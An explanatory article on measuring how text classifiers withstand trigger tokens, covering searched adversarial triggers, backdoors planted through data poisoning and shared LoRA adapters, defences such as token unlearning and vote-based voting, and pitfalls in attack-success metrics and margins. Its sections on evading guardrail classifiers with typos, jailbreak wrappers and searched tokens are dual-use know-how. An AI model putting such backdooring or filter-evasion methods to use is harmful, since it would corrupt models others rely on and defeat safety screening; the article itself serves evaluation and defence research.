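# Measuring how well classifiers withstand injected trigger tokens

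## What are trigger tokens, and what should a defence against them do?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, spam and ordinary mail, or fair and unfair contract clauses. Many classifiers start from a language model already trained on general text. A developer adds a small decision layer and trains the combination further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The result is called a pretrained classifier.

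A trigger token is a token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), or a short run of tokens, whose insertion pushes a classifier towards one particular wrong answer on many different inputs. A patient person can find an edit that fools a classifier on almost any single text, but a trigger also works on texts its finder never saw, so anyone else can reuse it.

### From token to decision

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, might receive the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." A tokeniser splits the sentence into ten tokens, nine words and a full stop, and adds a summary token at the front and a separator at the end. Each of these twelve tokens selects one row of a large table, which is the token's embedding. In the version of BERT that *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses, the table has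 30,522 rows of 768 numbers. The sentence therefore enters the model as twelve vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT adds information about the token's position to each vector.

Twelve layers follow. In every layer, each token's vector takes in a mixture of content from all the tokens, itself included. This operation is attention. For token $i$, the layer computes a match score $e_{ij}$ with every token $j$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes:

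$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ contributes. The layer adds $m_i$ to token $i$'s vector, passes the sum through a small network, and sends the result to the next layer.

The classifier ends by representing the whole text as a single hidden vector $h$ of 768 numbers, each of which is a hidden dimension. Some classifiers get $h$ by averaging the token vectors, which is called pooling, and others use only the summary token's vector. The layers in between also have hidden vectors, one per token. The decision layer computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$. With two classes, the answer changes when the score crosses a decision threshold, such as zero. With more classes, each class has its own score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest.

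An inserted token gets an embedding like any other, and from the first layer onwards it appears in the sum over $j$ for every other token. Because the weights must sum to one, any weight it takes reduces the weight on the real words. In a toy case, suppose that four tokens have equal match scores, so each has a weight of 1/4, and that their content on some "favourable" coordinate averages +0.8. A fifth token is then added whose exponentiated match score is four times that of each of the others. Its weight is 4/8, and the others drop to 1/8 each. If its own content on that coordinate is −1.6, the mixture becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1.6) = −0.4. If we ignore everything else a layer does and treat this coordinate as the score, with a threshold at zero, the added token has reversed the decision. In a real model, the trigger changes the mixture at every token at once, and by the second layer the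 real words' vectors already carry some of its content.

In models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an inserted trigger changes the hidden vectors only at its own position and later ones. This offers little protection, because a classifier built on such a model usually uses the last token's hidden vector, which an insertion anywhere in the text can change.

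Harmless tokens affect the classifier through the same mechanism. Adding "yesterday" to the sentence above changes all twelve vectors a little, but the answer most likely stays the same. A trigger differs from a harmless token in the size and direction of the change it causes.

### Where triggers come from

Some triggers exist in models that nobody has tampered with, and an attacker finds them by search. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) set out the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for the token sequence $t$ that minimises

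$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

which is the classifier's average loss, over many inputs $x$, when the wrong label $\tilde{y}$ counts as the correct one. Their search used the model's gradients, so it needed full access to the model. Three words in front of a film review cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three words cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On natural language inference, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, a single word took accuracy on the pairs that do follow from 89.94% to 0.55%.

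The classifiers behind these figures were recurrent networks and small attention models from before BERT, most of them with fixed word vectors. Pretrained transformers turned out to be no safer. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that five tokens found by search lowered the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. Ten tokens lowered it to 0.4%. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a BERT model for legal text that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. Eight tokens in the middle of a clause lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%.

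Triggers found by search are often gibberish. Song, Yu and colleagues' *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that the words of one trigger from Wallace and colleagues had an average frequency of 14 in the training data, against 6,700 for the words of ordinary inputs. A filter for rare words would catch that trigger. The paper also describes triggers drawn from a text generator, which are more or less fluent phrases and only modestly weaker. With eight words, they cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while the older method cut it to 2.85%. The fluent triggers are still detectable on average, but much less reliably. Human raters judged 44% of the texts containing them to be natural, against 23% for the older kind and 83% for untouched text.

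An attacker with access to the training data can plant a trigger, also called a backdoor, instead of searching for one. He adds a token of his choice to some training examples and gives them the label he wants, so the classifier learns to associate the token with that label during fine-tuning. When Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of a sentiment dataset with rare words, the resulting BERT classifier gave the attacker's label to 100% of the test texts that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on clean text was still 91.05%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would not notice the backdoor. In another of their tests, poisoning 0.7% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

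The tampering can also happen well upstream of the person who deploys the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) concerns adapters, small files of weight changes that people share on public hubs and merge into a base model. Adapters are usually made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices beside them. The width of these matrices is called the rank. Hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge them after a quick check at most.

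Triggers can also be accidental. A dataset may contain leftover markup, template text or dates that happen to occur with one label, and a model can learn to rely on them during fine-tuning. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) defines a token $t$ as spurious if the conditional entropy $H(y \mid t)$, the uncertainty about the label once the token is known, is far lower than for ordinary tokens. With two balanced classes, a word that appears equally often in both leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, while a token that occurs with one class 98% of the time leaves about 0.14 bits.

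To test how a model uses such a token, they added a single date to every training text of one class, fine-tuned with LoRA, and then added a date to all 25,000 test texts regardless of class. A model without the manipulated training split those texts 14,003 to 10,997. The manipulated model put 24,686 of them into the class tied to the date. When the date was tied to the other class instead, 24,488 went into that class. This is an extreme case, because a token that marks every example of one class and none of the other is a perfect predictor, and real accidents are rarely so clean. When only a quarter to a half of the training examples contained the token, the model still relied on it, and more so at higher LoRA ranks. Under much heavier contamination (a tenth of each text's length, in half the examples), the relation generally reversed and higher ranks did better. Mateos Salles (2026) repeats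 both findings in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis at Brown University, and points out how closely the accident resembles a deliberate backdoor, which has the same mechanism and differs only in intent.

The distinction between searched and accidental triggers is also less clear than it seems. Wallace and colleagues found that their inference triggers matched known biases in the dataset. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues skipped the search and used the eight words most strongly associated with the "fair" label in the training data. Those words cut accuracy from about 80% to about 60%, a far weaker effect than a searched trigger has, but choosing them required no access to the model.

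### What a defence can change

One option is to clean the input. ONION, a well-known defence of this type, deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a language model. Jiang and colleagues tested a version adapted for the training stage. On the sentiment data, it reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 21.18% but lowered clean accuracy by four points. When the trigger was a whole ordinary sentence, the success rate was still 71.38%, as expected, because a fluent trigger has no improbable words for the filter to delete. Mateos Salles tested two ways of rewriting the text, paraphrasing by language models and automatic grammar correction, and neither reliably removed the spurious tokens.

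A defender can instead repair the model. Backdoor Token Unlearning, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, rests on the observation that a planted trigger is an easy thing to learn, so training moves its embedding unusually far. The method has two stages:

1. Detection. Train only the embedding table on the suspect data and flag the tokens whose vectors moved farthest. Do it again with the layers between the table and the decision layer taken out, and a third time after removing the tokens that this second round flagged.
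2. Repair. Within each flagged embedding, compare every coordinate's change with $\bar{d}$, the average distance that a token's whole vector moved. Where the change is at least $\bar{d}$, overwrite the coordinate with that of the padding token, a blank filler. Keep the rest. Then fine-tune briefly on clean data.

If a vector moves a distance $\bar{d}$ and the movement is spread evenly over its 768 coordinates, each coordinate changes by $\bar{d}/\sqrt{768}$, or roughly $\bar{d}/28$. The repair rule overwrites only coordinates that moved about 28 times that far. This strictness helps explain why ordinary meaning survives.

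On the sentiment data, attack success rates fell from 100% to 5.97% for rare words and to 5.50% for the sentence trigger, while clean accuracy changed by no more than a point. Triggers in the form of a grammatical pattern were harder to defend against, with attacks still succeeding 24.36% of the time on the sentiment data and 37.39% on a dataset of news headlines. Jiang and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and leave open whether the method works on more advanced models. The method also looks for traces of training on poisoned data. A searched trigger needs no such training, so there may be nothing unusual in its embedding to find, and success against planted triggers is not evidence that the method works against searched ones.

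Retraining on known triggers has a related weakness. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) describe an attempt to defend an image classifier by fine-tuning it on perturbations computed in advance. Robustness improved only marginally, and they suggest the model had adapted just to that fixed set.

The remaining approach leaves suspicious tokens in place and limits how far any token can move the result. In the toy case, if the layer capped every inserted token's weight at 0.2, the mixture would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0.32, which is still above zero, so the decision would stand. TextGuard, a 2023 defence that Jiang and colleagues included in their comparison, limits influence through voting. It sorts the vocabulary into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group's words, and takes the majority decision. A three-word trigger can reach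 at most three groups, so with nine classifiers an 8–1 vote can shrink to 5–4 but cannot flip. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise the trigger, but it also reduces the influence of real words, and TextGuard's clean accuracy on the sentiment data was 88.37%, against 91.05% with no defence.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

The claim that a classifier resists trigger tokens can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. The results above show how much a classifier's resistance depends on each part of the threat model.

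A trigger's effect depends first on how many tokens it contains. Wallace and colleagues found that one trigger word reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. The effect also depends on position. Xu and colleagues found triggers more effective at the beginning of a clause than elsewhere, so a defence faces an easier test if triggers are placed only at the end of the text.

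The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. An attacker may have the model's weights, only the training data, or only a similar model. Song and colleagues found triggers using a recurrent network and applied them unchanged to a BERT classifier, whose accuracy dropped by about 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. An attacker who also knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against that specific defence.

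A claim must also state which inputs were attacked. Wallace and colleagues found single words that reduced accuracy on entailed pairs almost to zero. On contradictory pairs, the best words from the same search lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model, and a figure averaged over all pairs would hide that difference. Finally, a claim must report how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is immune to triggers but useless. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the detection threshold of their method so that it flagged more tokens, clean accuracy in the sentence-trigger test fell from 90.96% to 87.56%, and the attack's success rate did not improve (4.84% before, 4.87% after).

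A checkable goal for a defence might be that no run of up to three tokens, inserted at any position and chosen with full access to the weights, changes the decision on more than 5% of the correctly classified negative reviews in a given test set. The goal might also require that accuracy on untouched reviews drop by less than one point. Even this is hard to verify by trial, because BERT's vocabulary allows about 28 trillion three-token runs, and each can be inserted at many positions.

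Several measures help evaluate such a claim. The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs for which inserting the trigger changes the decision to the attacker's target. A benign insertion control repeats the measurement with the same number of harmless tokens in the same positions. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, positive when the decision is correct, and the margin shift is the change in margin that the trigger causes. In the toy case, the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.4, a shift of −1.2. The share of hidden dimensions affected is the fraction of coordinates that change by more than a stated tolerance. A certificate is a proof that no insertion within a stated limit can change the decision on a given input, and its certified radius is the largest number of inserted tokens that the proof covers.

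## How often does a trigger change the decision, and compared with what?

The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of eligible inputs that it moves to the attacker's target. Let $f$ be the classifier, $T(x)$ the text $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y$ the correct label and $y_t$ the target label. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in E : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|E|}, \qquad E = \{(x,y) : y \neq y_t,\ f(x) = y\}$$

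The set $E$ of eligible inputs excludes texts that belong to the target class, where the trigger has nothing to change, and texts that the classifier gets wrong without the trigger.

A report should give clean accuracy (the share of untouched texts that the classifier labels correctly) alongside this rate. For a classifier that flags content such as spam or unsafe requests, it should also give the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags).

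### The choice of denominator

Many papers use a different denominator. *BITE* (2022), which is about planted triggers, counts every test text whose label is not the target, including those that the classifier misclassifies even without the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) does the same. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) defines the rate over all samples that contain the trigger and does not mention excluding any.

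Suppose a test set has 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, and the classifier gets 90% of each right. An attacker wants reviews to be classified as positive. The trigger flips 90 of the 450 correctly classified negative reviews, and the 50 that were already wrong stay wrong. All 500 positive reviews are classified as positive. The table compares this trigger with one that changes no decisions.

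| Denominator | Useless trigger | Actual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified negative reviews (450) | 0% | 20% |
| All negative reviews (500) | 10% | 28% |
| All reviews (1,000) | 50% | 64% |

All three figures in the last column describe the same trigger and classifier. A defence that does nothing could appear to cut the attack success rate from 64% to 20% if its developer took the first figure from a paper that measured the rate differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that measure different things.

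### The same texts on an untampered model

Even with the right denominator, a high rate doesn't prove that a planted trigger is responsible. The edited text might have fooled any classifier. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, check this by training two copies of a classifier, $f_c$ on clean data and $f_p$ on partly poisoned data, and giving both the same triggered test set $T_p$. They call the gap the attack success rate difference:

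$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)|$$

Triggers made of inserted words produce a large gap between poisoned and clean classifiers. The poisoned BERT classifier gave the target label to 100% of the triggered film-review sentences, and the clean one gave it to 8.92%. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 91 percentage points of the poisoned classifier's rate.

Writing-style triggers do much worse on this measure. When the attack rewrote the same sentences in a Biblical style, the poisoned model gave the target label to 94.70% of them, but the clean model, which was not trained on the trigger, gave it to 79.98%. On a hate-speech dataset rewritten in a poetic style, the rates were 90.04% for the poisoned model and 88.55% for the clean one. Poisoning added only about 1.5 percentage points there, so reporting the 90.04% alone would make the backdoor look far more effective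 than it was.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues found two causes. Rewriting produced strange text, unlike anything in the training data (they put 21.1% of one test set in this category). It also sometimes changed the sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label became correct. Inserting a token rarely changes the meaning as much, but it can still make the attacker's label correct, so a tester should read a sample of the flipped texts.

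When the measure is used to score a defence, the absolute value in the formula hides whether the defended model's rate is above or below the clean model's. If the clean model's rate is 9%, defended models at 2% and 16% both get a difference of 7 points. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this. The paper's comparison of defences is also hard to rely on, because in nearly every row its figures for the word filter ONION equal the undefended differences to the second decimal. Either the filter had almost no effect on any dataset, or the table repeats the undefended numbers.

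Testers can compare the attacked model with an untampered one only when the trigger was planted. With a searched trigger, the attacked model is itself untampered, so the tester needs another baseline.

### Harmless tokens in the same places

One comparison is the benign insertion control, which puts harmless tokens where the trigger would go. *CLASP* (2026), which concerns a defence for language models against strings that corrupt their internal state, describes a careful way to build the matched texts. The procedure inserts trigger strings into files at random character positions, then repeats this with harmless strings and the same random seed, so the same files get insertions at the same positions and only the content of the strings differs. For testing a classifier, the harmless strings should also have as many tokens as the trigger, because every extra token takes some attention away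 from the real words.

Comparing a trigger with a random word as a control can completely change how a result is interpreted. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a single word found by search cut accuracy for one pair of labels from 91.0% to 0.1%, but a random word cut it to 0.6%. For a second pair, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 1.4% with the searched word and to 10.4% with a random one. For a third, it fell from 79.5% to 66.1% and 66.7%, respectively.

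In the first case, the search contributed half a percentage point. The classifier was failing on almost any extra word, so a defence that blocked only the word found by the search would have achieved almost nothing. One random word is a weak control, though, because it might be unrepresentative. It is better to try a hundred random strings of the same length and report where the trigger ranks among them.

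Because the trigger and the harmless string go into the same texts, the tester can compare the outcomes text by text. Say that there are 400 eligible inputs. The trigger flips 60, the harmless string flips 20, and 15 of these are the same texts. Then 45 texts flip only with the trigger and 5 only with the harmless string. The excess is (45 − 5)/400, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

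$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{45 + 5 - \frac{(45-5)^2}{400}} \approx 0.017$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 6.7 to 13.3 points. If the tester had used two unrelated sets of 400 texts, the standard error would have been 0.021.

### Counting over the whole vocabulary

An attack success rate describes one trigger. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define two measures that cover every word the classifier knows. They take the set $D^+$ of texts that the classifier gets right and a vocabulary $V$, and fill in a table $A$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if word $w_j$ can make the classifier wrong on text $i$ by replacing one of its words, at whatever position works, and 0 otherwise. The single-word flip capability $\kappa$ of a word is the share of texts it can flip, and the robustness $\rho$ of the classifier is the share of all text-word pairs that don't flip:

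$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_i A_{ij}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

So $\rho$ is one minus the average $\kappa$, and it can be high even when an attacker can flip every text. Suppose there are four texts and a vocabulary of five words, where one word flips texts 1, 2 and 3, another flips text 4, and the other three flip none. The $\kappa$ values are 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, so $\rho$ is 0.8, but an attacker who can choose a different word for each text can flip all four.

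The real figures show the same pattern. Filling in the whole table for a BERT classifier took 197 GPU hours on a news dataset and 115 on film reviews. $\rho$ was fairly high, at 90.9% for the news and 83.8% for the reviews, but 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the reviews. Among the top 0.1% of words, the figure reached 38.7% and 49.4%. An attack that tried only the 50 strongest words succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the reviews, counting only cases where the new text stayed close in meaning to the old one.

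A defence can improve $\rho$ without lowering the attack's success rate. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues retrained classifiers on texts with single words replaced. For DistilBERT on film reviews, $\rho$ rose from 85.6% to 99.8% on the training data and from 72.7% to 79.6% on the test data, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%. On the news data, the same defence cut the success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7%. Since the two measures do not always move together, a report should give both.

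The full count is too slow for routine use. The paper's shortcut ranks replacements by how likely they seem to change the decision, tests them in that order, and stops after a set number of consecutive failures. Its only possible error is to miss successful flips, so it can only overestimate $\rho$, making the classifier look more robust than it is. The paper's figures are also for replacing words, which removes evidence as well as adding some, so they don't carry over directly to inserted tokens.

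### Counting insertions

An attacker can insert a trigger more than once. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, argue that a success rate at a fixed number of copies mostly reflects text length: one copy may never flip a long email, while a large number will flip any short sentence. They count copies instead. The effectiveness value $E$ is the smallest number of copies that flips a given text, and the stealthiness value $S$ is the share of the text that those copies amount to:

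$$S = \frac{E \cdot l_{\text{trigger}}}{l_{\text{text}}}$$

with lengths in characters. A three-letter trigger that must appear twice in a 300-character review has $E = 2$ and $S = 6/300 = 0.02$. Low values of both mean a stronger attack, so a defender wants them high.

For five planted triggers, the average $E$ was 1.00 on film-review sentences and 6.17 on Ling-Spam, an email dataset whose texts are about 38 times as long. The average $S$ was 0.025 for the sentences and 0.009 for the emails, so the attacker needed a smaller share of the text in the emails, even though they look much more resistant when measured by $E$.

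Effectiveness and success rate can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Shen, Ji and colleagues compared backdoors that different methods had planted with the same symbol as the trigger. One had a success rate of 98.7% and an average $E$ of 4.38, while another had a success rate of 59.8% but a better average $E$ of 2.63. This is likely because the success-rate test put the trigger at the beginning of the text, while the test for $E$ scattered copies at random.

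An average $E$ also needs a rule for texts that never flip. If a defence protects 90% of texts completely and the other 10% flip at the first copy of the trigger, the average over flipped texts is 1, the worst possible score. A tester can avoid this by reporting the attack success rate for each number of copies.

### One trigger or any of many

An attacker with $K$ triggers can try them all on a text and needs only one to work. If trigger $k$ alone succeeds at rate $p_k$, the share of texts that at least one trigger flips satisfies

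$$\max_k p_k \ \leq\ p_{\text{any}} \ \leq\ \min\Big(1, \sum_k p_k\Big)$$

The lower end applies when every trigger flips the same texts, and the upper end when no text is vulnerable to more than one trigger. If the triggers worked independently, the share of texts flipped by at least one would be $1 - \prod_k (1-p_k)$. Ten triggers that each succeed 5% of the time could therefore flip from 5% to 50% of the texts, and would flip about 40% if they worked independently.

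Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen chatbot traffic for unsafe content. They report how often a single change to a prompt causes a miss and how often at least one of several changes does. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and a control set of 100 safe ones. Five kinds of typing error each caused the most popular model, Llama Guard 3 8B, to miss between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts. At least one of the five worked on 20% of the prompts. This figure would have been 39% if the errors had worked independently, so they tended to work on the same prompts. With 84 ready-made texts that people wrap around a request to get it past a filter, the average miss rate was 10%, and for every prompt at least one of the texts worked.

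They also searched for tokens to add to unsafe prompts. A single added token got these prompts past the models 44.5% of the time on average. Averaging the results for each model gives about 78% with two tokens and 96% with four. They searched for tokens that suit a given prompt, so these figures are closer to an any-of-$K$ rate than to the rate for one reusable trigger, which would presumably be lower.

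The rates cover all 100 unsafe prompts, including those that a model missed without any attack. Models missed about 7 of these on average, but Shield Gemma 9B, the worst, missed 28, and Granite Guardian 3 2B missed only 1. With one added token, Shield Gemma missed 61 and Granite missed 41. If each model missed the same prompts again, the token changed the decision on 33 of the 72 prompts that Shield Gemma had caught (46%) and 40 of the 99 that Granite had caught (40%), so most of the 20-point gap came from prompts that Shield Gemma missed even without the token.

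The four Granite models almost never missed an unsafe prompt with typing errors. However, when Bassani and Sanchez put such errors into safe prompts, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged between 40% and 62% of them, up from 3% without the errors. When they replaced letters with similar-looking characters, all four models flagged more than 90% of the safe prompts. The models had apparently learned to reject odd-looking text regardless of its meaning. The results include no test of the searched tokens on safe prompts and no row for random tokens, so we don't know how much of the 44.5% is due to the search.

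### How much a test can miss

Every rate so far comes from a sample, and a sample of zero failures is easy to over-read. Suppose that a tester inserts a trigger into 300 eligible texts and none of them flips. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a test on 300 texts finds zero failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. For an email filter that sees a million spam messages a day, that is 10,000 messages a day. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) tested each of its triggers on 300 texts. With 100 texts, as in the guardrail study, the true rate could be as high as about 3% even with zero failures.

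Small samples also make targets hard to verify. If a defence must keep the rate below 5% and 9 of 300 texts flip, the measured rate is 3%. But a classifier with a true rate of 5% would have 9 or fewer flips about 7% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out 5% at the usual significance level, though 8 flips would have.

These calculations concern the texts. The choice of triggers is a separate sample, and usually a much worse one. Suppose that 5 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are triggers and the tester tries 1,000 tokens at random. Each trigger has a 98% chance of being left out, and the chance of missing all five is about

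$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

Nine times out of ten, the test with random tokens finds none of the five trigger tokens, and trying each token on more texts doesn't improve those odds. The tester would need to try about 22,500 tokens, or 45% of the vocabulary, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random tokens are a good baseline, but trying them is a very poor way to find triggers, and an attacker who can see the model's gradients won't search at random.

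### Low rates that mislead

Sometimes a trigger fails because it never reaches the classifier. Software often shortens or rewrites text before passing it to a model, which can delete the trigger. A forum post from July 2026 describes a test harness that ran 916,200 trials to measure how often this happens. In half of the trials, the harness inserted harmless marker strings into conversations and documents, applied common methods for fitting text into a limited window, and checked whether the marker remained in the final tokens. The other half had no marker, as a control, and the harness never reported one in them.

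When the software cut text from the front, 21% of the markers at the start survived, compared with 94% of those at the end. When it kept only the most recent messages, 33% of the markers at the start survived. These figures come from one developer's project, which was not peer reviewed and did not measure any model's decisions. The percentages depend on the length of the texts and the size of the window. A classifier of short reviews may not lose any markers this way.

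When truncation removes some triggers, the measured success rate is the share of triggers that reach the classifier multiplied by the share of those that flip the decision. If 21% of triggers arrive and 90% of those flip the decision, the tester records a success rate of 19%. The classifier then looks fairly robust even though it has almost no resistance to the triggers it receives. Testers can correct for this by logging the final tokens for each trial and reporting the success rate among trials where the trigger arrived, alongside the overall rate. If the deployed system cuts text in the same way, the overall rate does describe what would happen to triggers at the start, but an attacker can avoid the cut by putting the trigger at the end.

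A planted trigger can also have a low success rate by design. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) describes an attacker who deliberately weakens the link between trigger and target before handing over the model. In experiments on image classifiers, as the success rate fell, four well-known backdoor detection methods passed the weakened models as clean. The models were still biased towards the attacker's target, because moving a triggered image to that target took fewer optimisation steps than on a clean model. The numbers may not carry over to text, but the argument about success rates doesn't depend on images.

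A trigger that rarely changes the decision can still be useful to an attacker with a copy of the model, who can try many inputs in private and submit one that works. If the trigger succeeds on 2% of texts, independently, an attacker with 100 candidate texts has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A tester has to distinguish the same weak effect from ordinary error across a whole sample. If the trigger flips 6 of 300 decisions and the benign insertion control flips 4, the tester would have no reason to suspect anything.

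## How close does a trigger push the score to the decision threshold?

A trigger that flips 6 decisions in 300, when harmless tokens flip 4, may still have moved almost every score towards the wrong answer. The margin records that movement. With two classes, let $y$ be +1 if the correct answer needs a score above the decision threshold $\tau$, and −1 if it needs a score below it. A text $x$ with score $s(x)$ has the margin

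$$m(x) = y\,(s(x) - \tau)$$

With more classes, the margin is the raw score, or logit, $z_y$ of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Either way, the margin shift is $\Delta(x) = m(T(x)) - m(x)$, and a correct decision flips when the shift is negative and larger in size than the margin. Attackers can also use the margin to guide their search, looking for triggers that lower it.

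### Damage that a count misses

Suppose three texts have margins of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and a trigger shifts each margin by −0.5. A defence halves the shift without changing the clean margins.

| Text | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, defence | Two copies, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The defence only halves the trigger's effect, even though it lowers the attack success rate from one in three to zero. Text C is just 0.05 away from flipping, and a second copy of the trigger would flip it again if the effects of the two copies add.

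The shifts from multiple copies of a trigger may not add. In the toy attention layer from the first section, one copy received half the attention and moved the score from 0.8 to −0.4. Two copies would receive two thirds of the attention and move the score to −0.8, so the second copy shifts the score by only −0.4, compared with −1.2 for the first. A deeper network might instead react more strongly to the second copy than to the first. It's safer to measure the shift for each number of copies than to multiply the shift from one copy.

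Margins also give more information than flip counts when the test set is small. Suppose that, across the 300 texts above, the trigger shifts the margin by −0.30 on average and the harmless tokens shift it by −0.05. If the difference between the two shifts has a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, the standard error of the average difference is $0.5/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.03$. The gap of 0.25 is more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be chance, whereas the difference between 6 and 4 flips could easily be chance.

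With more than two classes, a trigger can raise the logit of the attacker's target class without changing the margin. For example, a news classifier might give the correct class a logit of 4.0, the runner-up 3.0 and the target 1.0. A trigger that raises the target's logit to 2.5 leaves the margin at 1.0, because the runner-up is still the highest wrong class, but it halves the gap between the correct class and the target from 3.0 to 1.5. When the attacker has a particular target, the tester should record that gap as well.

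### Why raw margins cannot be compared between models

Doubling every logit (and, with two classes, the threshold) doubles every margin and every margin shift but changes no decision. Shrinking the logits can therefore make a useless defence look good. In the example, halving every logit cuts the trigger's shift from −0.5 to −0.25, the same as the defence did. But the clean margins also halve, to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.15, so the trigger still flips text C.

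In practice, developers rescale logits using temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers. It divides every logit by a constant before converting it to a probability. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that detects prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text for a language model to follow). The larger version missed the same 39,119 attacks before and after rescaling, but the average attack probability it gave them rose from 0.0107 to 0.2869. Those probabilities correspond to logits of about −4.5 and −0.9, so rescaling made the missed attacks appear five times closer to the threshold.

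Probabilities are a poor scale for margins because they flatten out near 0 and 1. A drop in the logit from 8 to 6 lowers the probability by 0.002, while a drop from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46.

One remedy is to divide by the size of the decision layer's weights. If the score is $s = w \cdot h + b$, the hidden vector $h$ lies at a distance

$$\frac{|s - \tau|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

from the surface where the decision changes. With several classes, the tester divides the gap to each wrong class $j$ by $\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert$ and takes the smallest result. This cancels any rescaling of the decision layer, but not of the hidden vector. A model with hidden vectors twice as long and weights half as large produces the same scores, yet its distances are twice as large.

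Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the clean texts' scores avoids that problem. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a shift of −0.5 is a third of a standard deviation, and it remains a third however the developer rescales the scores. The result still depends on which texts are used, so the tester has to use the same ones for every model.

For a single text, the simplest measure is the shift divided by the margin. Without the defence, the trigger shifts the score by 25% of the margin for text A, 42% for B and 167% for C. Anything over 100% flips the classification. With the defence, the figure for C is 83%.

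### Why the lowest margins matter most

The three clean margins average 1.17. A classifier with margins of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0 has the same average, but the trigger flips none of its decisions. Averages also overstate the defended model's robustness. With the trigger present, its margins still average 0.92, even though one is 0.05. An attacker who can choose or rewrite the text needs only one text with a small margin.

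A low percentile of the margins is steadier than the single lowest margin, which depends on one text and tends to fall as the test set grows. In a test of 300 texts, 15 texts are at or below the 5th percentile. The tester should calculate each text's margin with the trigger in place and then take the percentile. Subtracting the average shift from a low percentile of the clean margins gives the wrong answer if the trigger shifts texts with small margins more than those with large ones.

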